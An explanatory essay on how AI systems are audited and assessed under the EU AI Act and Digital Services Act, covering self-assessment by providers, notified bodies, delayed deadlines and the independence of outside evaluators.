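The usual proposal for giving an auditor access to real records is a secure access environment. She analyses the records on a system from which she cannot copy them, and staff check her results before she takes them away. The system and staff cost money, and the checks slow her down. Vetting auditors may also exclude the journalists and consumer groups who are most likely to suspect a problem. If the company runs the environment, it chooses which records to include and can learn from her queries what she suspects.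 A public body would be a better host, though it would still depend on the company for the data.

An auditor can also guess people's groups from their names or postcodes. This avoids asking anyone about their ethnicity, but the guesses are themselves sensitive, and wrong ones tend to hide discrimination. For two groups of equal size, if the auditor misclassifies a share *e* of each and her errors are unrelated to the program's decisions, then

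$$\text{measured gap} = (1-2e)\times\text{true gap}$$

If 15% of people are placed in the wrong group, a true gap of ten percentage points looks like seven. An auditor can correct for this if she knows her error rate, but to estimate it she needs some people whose real group she knows. She could ask volunteers, though they may differ from people who don't volunteer.

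## Who does the checking under the EU AI Act

The EU will soon require many of the records an auditor needs. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because people use them in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. Others are high-risk because they belong to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device.

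Before a high-risk system is sold or put into use, its provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, an outside organisation designated under EU law, called a notified body, does the assessment. In seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, the provider does it itself.

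### What the provider must write down

Article 10 requires a provider to account for where its training and test data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, what the provider assumes they measure, which biases they may contain and which gaps remain. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act sets no figure for "sufficiently representative", but a firm would struggle to defend a set of training CVs with a much smaller share of women than its pool of applicants. The duty to state assumptions may matter more, because a firm that uses managers' past decisions as its measure of a good applicant will have to write that down, and an auditor can then question it.

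Article 11 requires the provider to complete technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation should let a regulator or notified body judge whether the system complies. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that someone can later trace a fault or notice that the system has changed. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. Six months is short for a hiring program, because a firm that recruits graduates once a year could delete one year's logs before the next round began, and nobody could compare the two rounds.

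Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for testing, data management, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This requirement is a close legal counterpart to Boujemaa's distinction between "ethical" and "responsible", because a company that had a good code of ethics but put nobody in charge of complaints would be breaking the law.

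### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 sets the assessment procedure for each kind of system. Systems used in employment, education, credit and the other non-biometric areas of Annex III go through "internal control". According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an online copy of the law, this procedure has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It then verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. Once satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

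None of these steps involves running the system. The Act does require testing before sale, so the file should contain results, but the company that designed the tests also decides whether they were good enough.

Biometric systems such as face recognition are the exception within Annex III. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can issue as a substitute. Otherwise they need a notified body. Face recognition therefore needs an outside check until the standards exist, after which a provider that follows them can do without one.

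A regulated product goes through the assessment its safety law prescribes, with the AI requirements added. If that law requires a notified body, the body examines the AI too. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers that add AI keep this option if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

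### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists employment among the stand-alone (Annex III) uses, so recruitment software has the earlier deadline.

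Legislators said the delay was mainly because the standards and the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the system were late. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's standards organisation, Danish Standards, likewise explains that companies were meant to have the standards before the requirements took effect.

A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into working procedures. If the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. EN 18286 is the standard for the quality management system. In *Compliance you cannot demonstrate is compliance you do not have* (2026), Willy Tadema explains that choosing harmonised standards reduces how much a provider has to justify for itself. Tadema also warns that many companies believe their certificate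 for ISO/IEC 42001, a worldwide standard for managing AI, gives them the same presumption. It doesn't, because that standard wasn't written to match the Act.

The new dates also leave a large gap for older systems. If a hiring program first goes on sale in November 2027, its provider can keep selling the same model to private employers indefinitely and has to comply only if it significantly changes the design. The program could still be ranking applicants in 2035 without ever having had a conformity assessment, even one by its own provider. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

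### A hiring filter

Software that filters or ranks job applications is high-risk under Annex III, so its provider assesses it by internal control. A provider may argue that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a standard format. That exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most programs that rank people do not qualify.

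Only the provider's own staff need to see the data and test results before launch. Afterwards, the national market surveillance authority, which regulates products already on sale, can demand full access to the documentation and data. It can also obtain the source code if its other checks are not enough. A body that enforces discrimination law can get the documentation through that authority and ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

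The public can read an entry in an EU database that includes the declaration of conformity, a short description of the system's data and logic, and the instructions for use. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. This is more than most applicants can find out today. But the provider produces these figures itself, and the documents an outsider would need to check them stay private.

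Providers who claim the exemption must also register. The Omnibus dropped the requirement that they publish a short summary of their grounds, although regulators can still ask for the full assessment. Outsiders who suspect that a provider has wrongly claimed the exemption therefore have less information than they would have had under the original Act.

### Software that reads medical scans

Under EU medical-device law, a notified body must normally assess software that looks for tumours on scans, and this requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

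The notified body can see much more than the buyer of a hiring filter. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it. It can ask for more tests, and it must run its own if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's. Once other reasonable means have failed, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. If the training data fall short, the manufacturer has to retrain the system before applying again. An assessor with this access could split the mammogram results by age and find the cancers the software misses in younger women.

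Patients can look up whether a device has a certificate, but they will not normally see the notified body's reasoning. The Act treats software that keeps learning in roughly the same way as the FDA's change control plans do. Changes do not require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

Some of these requirements could still be reduced, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection and particular AI requirements need not apply in full. The European Union has already moved machinery from the Act's main regime to its own sector's rules, but medical devices remain under the main regime. Notified bodies already working under product laws may assess AI for now if the authorities have vetted their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act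 by 28 January 2028.

### An online recommender

A program that recommends videos or shoes is not usually high-risk, so the AI Act requires no conformity assessment. But if it runs on a very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, it comes under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law.

Article 37 of that law requires such platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor gets access to all relevant data and premises and can question staff. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The audit opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform has a month to respond to any recommendations and must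 publish the report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential material.

A company that sells a hiring filter faces no such requirement, even though its product may keep someone from getting a job. This is because legislators designed the two laws differently. The AI Act borrows from product safety rules, under which a manufacturer certifies a product before selling it. The Digital Services Act is closer to financial regulation, under which a company that affects millions of people must have its accounts examined every year.

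The yearly audit has limits too. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, who judges whether it has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates, not whether a particular recommendation served the user. Google Maps is on the list of very large platforms, so it undergoes yearly audits, but an auditor could give it a positive opinion without counting how many routes pass paying shops. A carmaker's built-in satnav has no such audit, and neither does the recommender of a retailer that sells only its own goods.

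The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to enforce the AI Act for AI built into these very large platforms. The starting point is the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office may enter premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system. It may also, at its discretion, appoint independent external auditors to assist it. They are the AI Act's closest equivalent to the auditor that Boujemaa's argument implies.

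### How much of Boujemaa's case became law

Open searches found no statement by Boujemaa on the AI Act. IKEA has welcomed the Act, but the company's position is not evidence of what she thinks. Any comparison between her views and the Act therefore has to start from her earlier demands.

The Act requires most of the records Boujemaa asked for. Article 10 makes data governance a legal duty that covers most of the data faults on her slides. Logging and technical documentation provide traceability. A system built to meet these articles would also be a fair example of what she calls "accountable-by-design", since the provider has to prepare for inspection while still developing the product.

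On paper, the Act also largely meets her call to empower regulators. Authorities can demand data, documents and, as a last resort, code. But she asked for tools, and legal powers are only part of what an authority needs. An inspector with a right to ten million log entries also needs software to analyse them and colleagues who understand the results. The Act requires governments to fund their authorities adequately, but several had been slow even to set them up.

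The Act also eases the conflict with privacy law, mostly for providers. A new Article 4a lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may access the data. A provider can check its hiring program for ethnic bias, but it cannot use this permission to give the same data to an independent auditor. The auditor would need another legal basis to repeat the check.

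The Act meets Boujemaa's demands least on the question of whom users have to trust, because a declaration of conformity is the provider's own statement. It carries more weight than an ethics charter, since a provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover and must have the supporting documents ready if a regulator asks. Still, a job applicant cannot check the declaration, and in most cases nobody independent has checked it for her. Under the Act, much as under the AI HLEG's guidelines, a hiring filter has to be open to inspection but may never be inspected.

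### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics of this arrangement worry about audit-washing, in which a weak audit gives people false assurance and leaves them worse informed than no audit would. The CE mark could easily have this effect, because an employer choosing between two hiring programs will see it on both, even if one maker tested its program for months and the other filled in the forms in a week. When a notified body has taken part in the procedure, its identification number follows the mark, but few buyers know to look for it. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can mislead in the same way, since an outsider may have audited the company's management without examining the product.

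*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the assigned procedure changes the requirements for assessment bodies, and finds regulatory blind spots. The requirements are weakest under internal control, where a provider's own assessor doesn't first have to demonstrate independence and expertise as a notified body does.

An outside audit can mislead people too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence before they arrived. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical-device manufacturers at least once every five years.

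Recent deals between AI developers and outside assessors show how much independence depends on access, money and the right to publish. Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives the nonprofit METR "employee-like access" and that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, including the nonprofit Transluce. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment, but that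 OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and bars it from publishing results about internal-only models.

Defenders of self-assessment point to the cost of audits and the shortage of auditors. A small company with one hiring product would have to pay for an outside assessment and perhaps wait months for it, while a large competitor could manage both the expense and the delay. Few people can assess a hiring system well. If the law suddenly required thousands of audits, many would probably be hasty, which could lead to the audit-washing that critics fear.

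Defenders can also cite supervision after sale. Providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents, anyone can complain to a regulator, and a person affected by a high-risk system's decision can often ask for an explanation. Like liability, this supervision works much less well when the harm is hard to see. A rejected applicant can ask the employer what part the software played in her own case, but she will not learn from the answer whether the software ranks women lower in general. Regulators could find this out by inspecting systems before anyone complains, so the defence depends heavily on how often they do.

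The shortage of assessors is a better argument for the exemption, but it justifies only a temporary one. The Act's preamble describes limited use of outside assessors as suitable "at least in an initial phase", and Article 43 lets the Commission extend notified-body checks to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 43*. The Omnibus left this power intact and gave Europe 16 more months to train assessors for Annex III systems, but biometrics is still the only Annex III area for which a notified body can seek designation.
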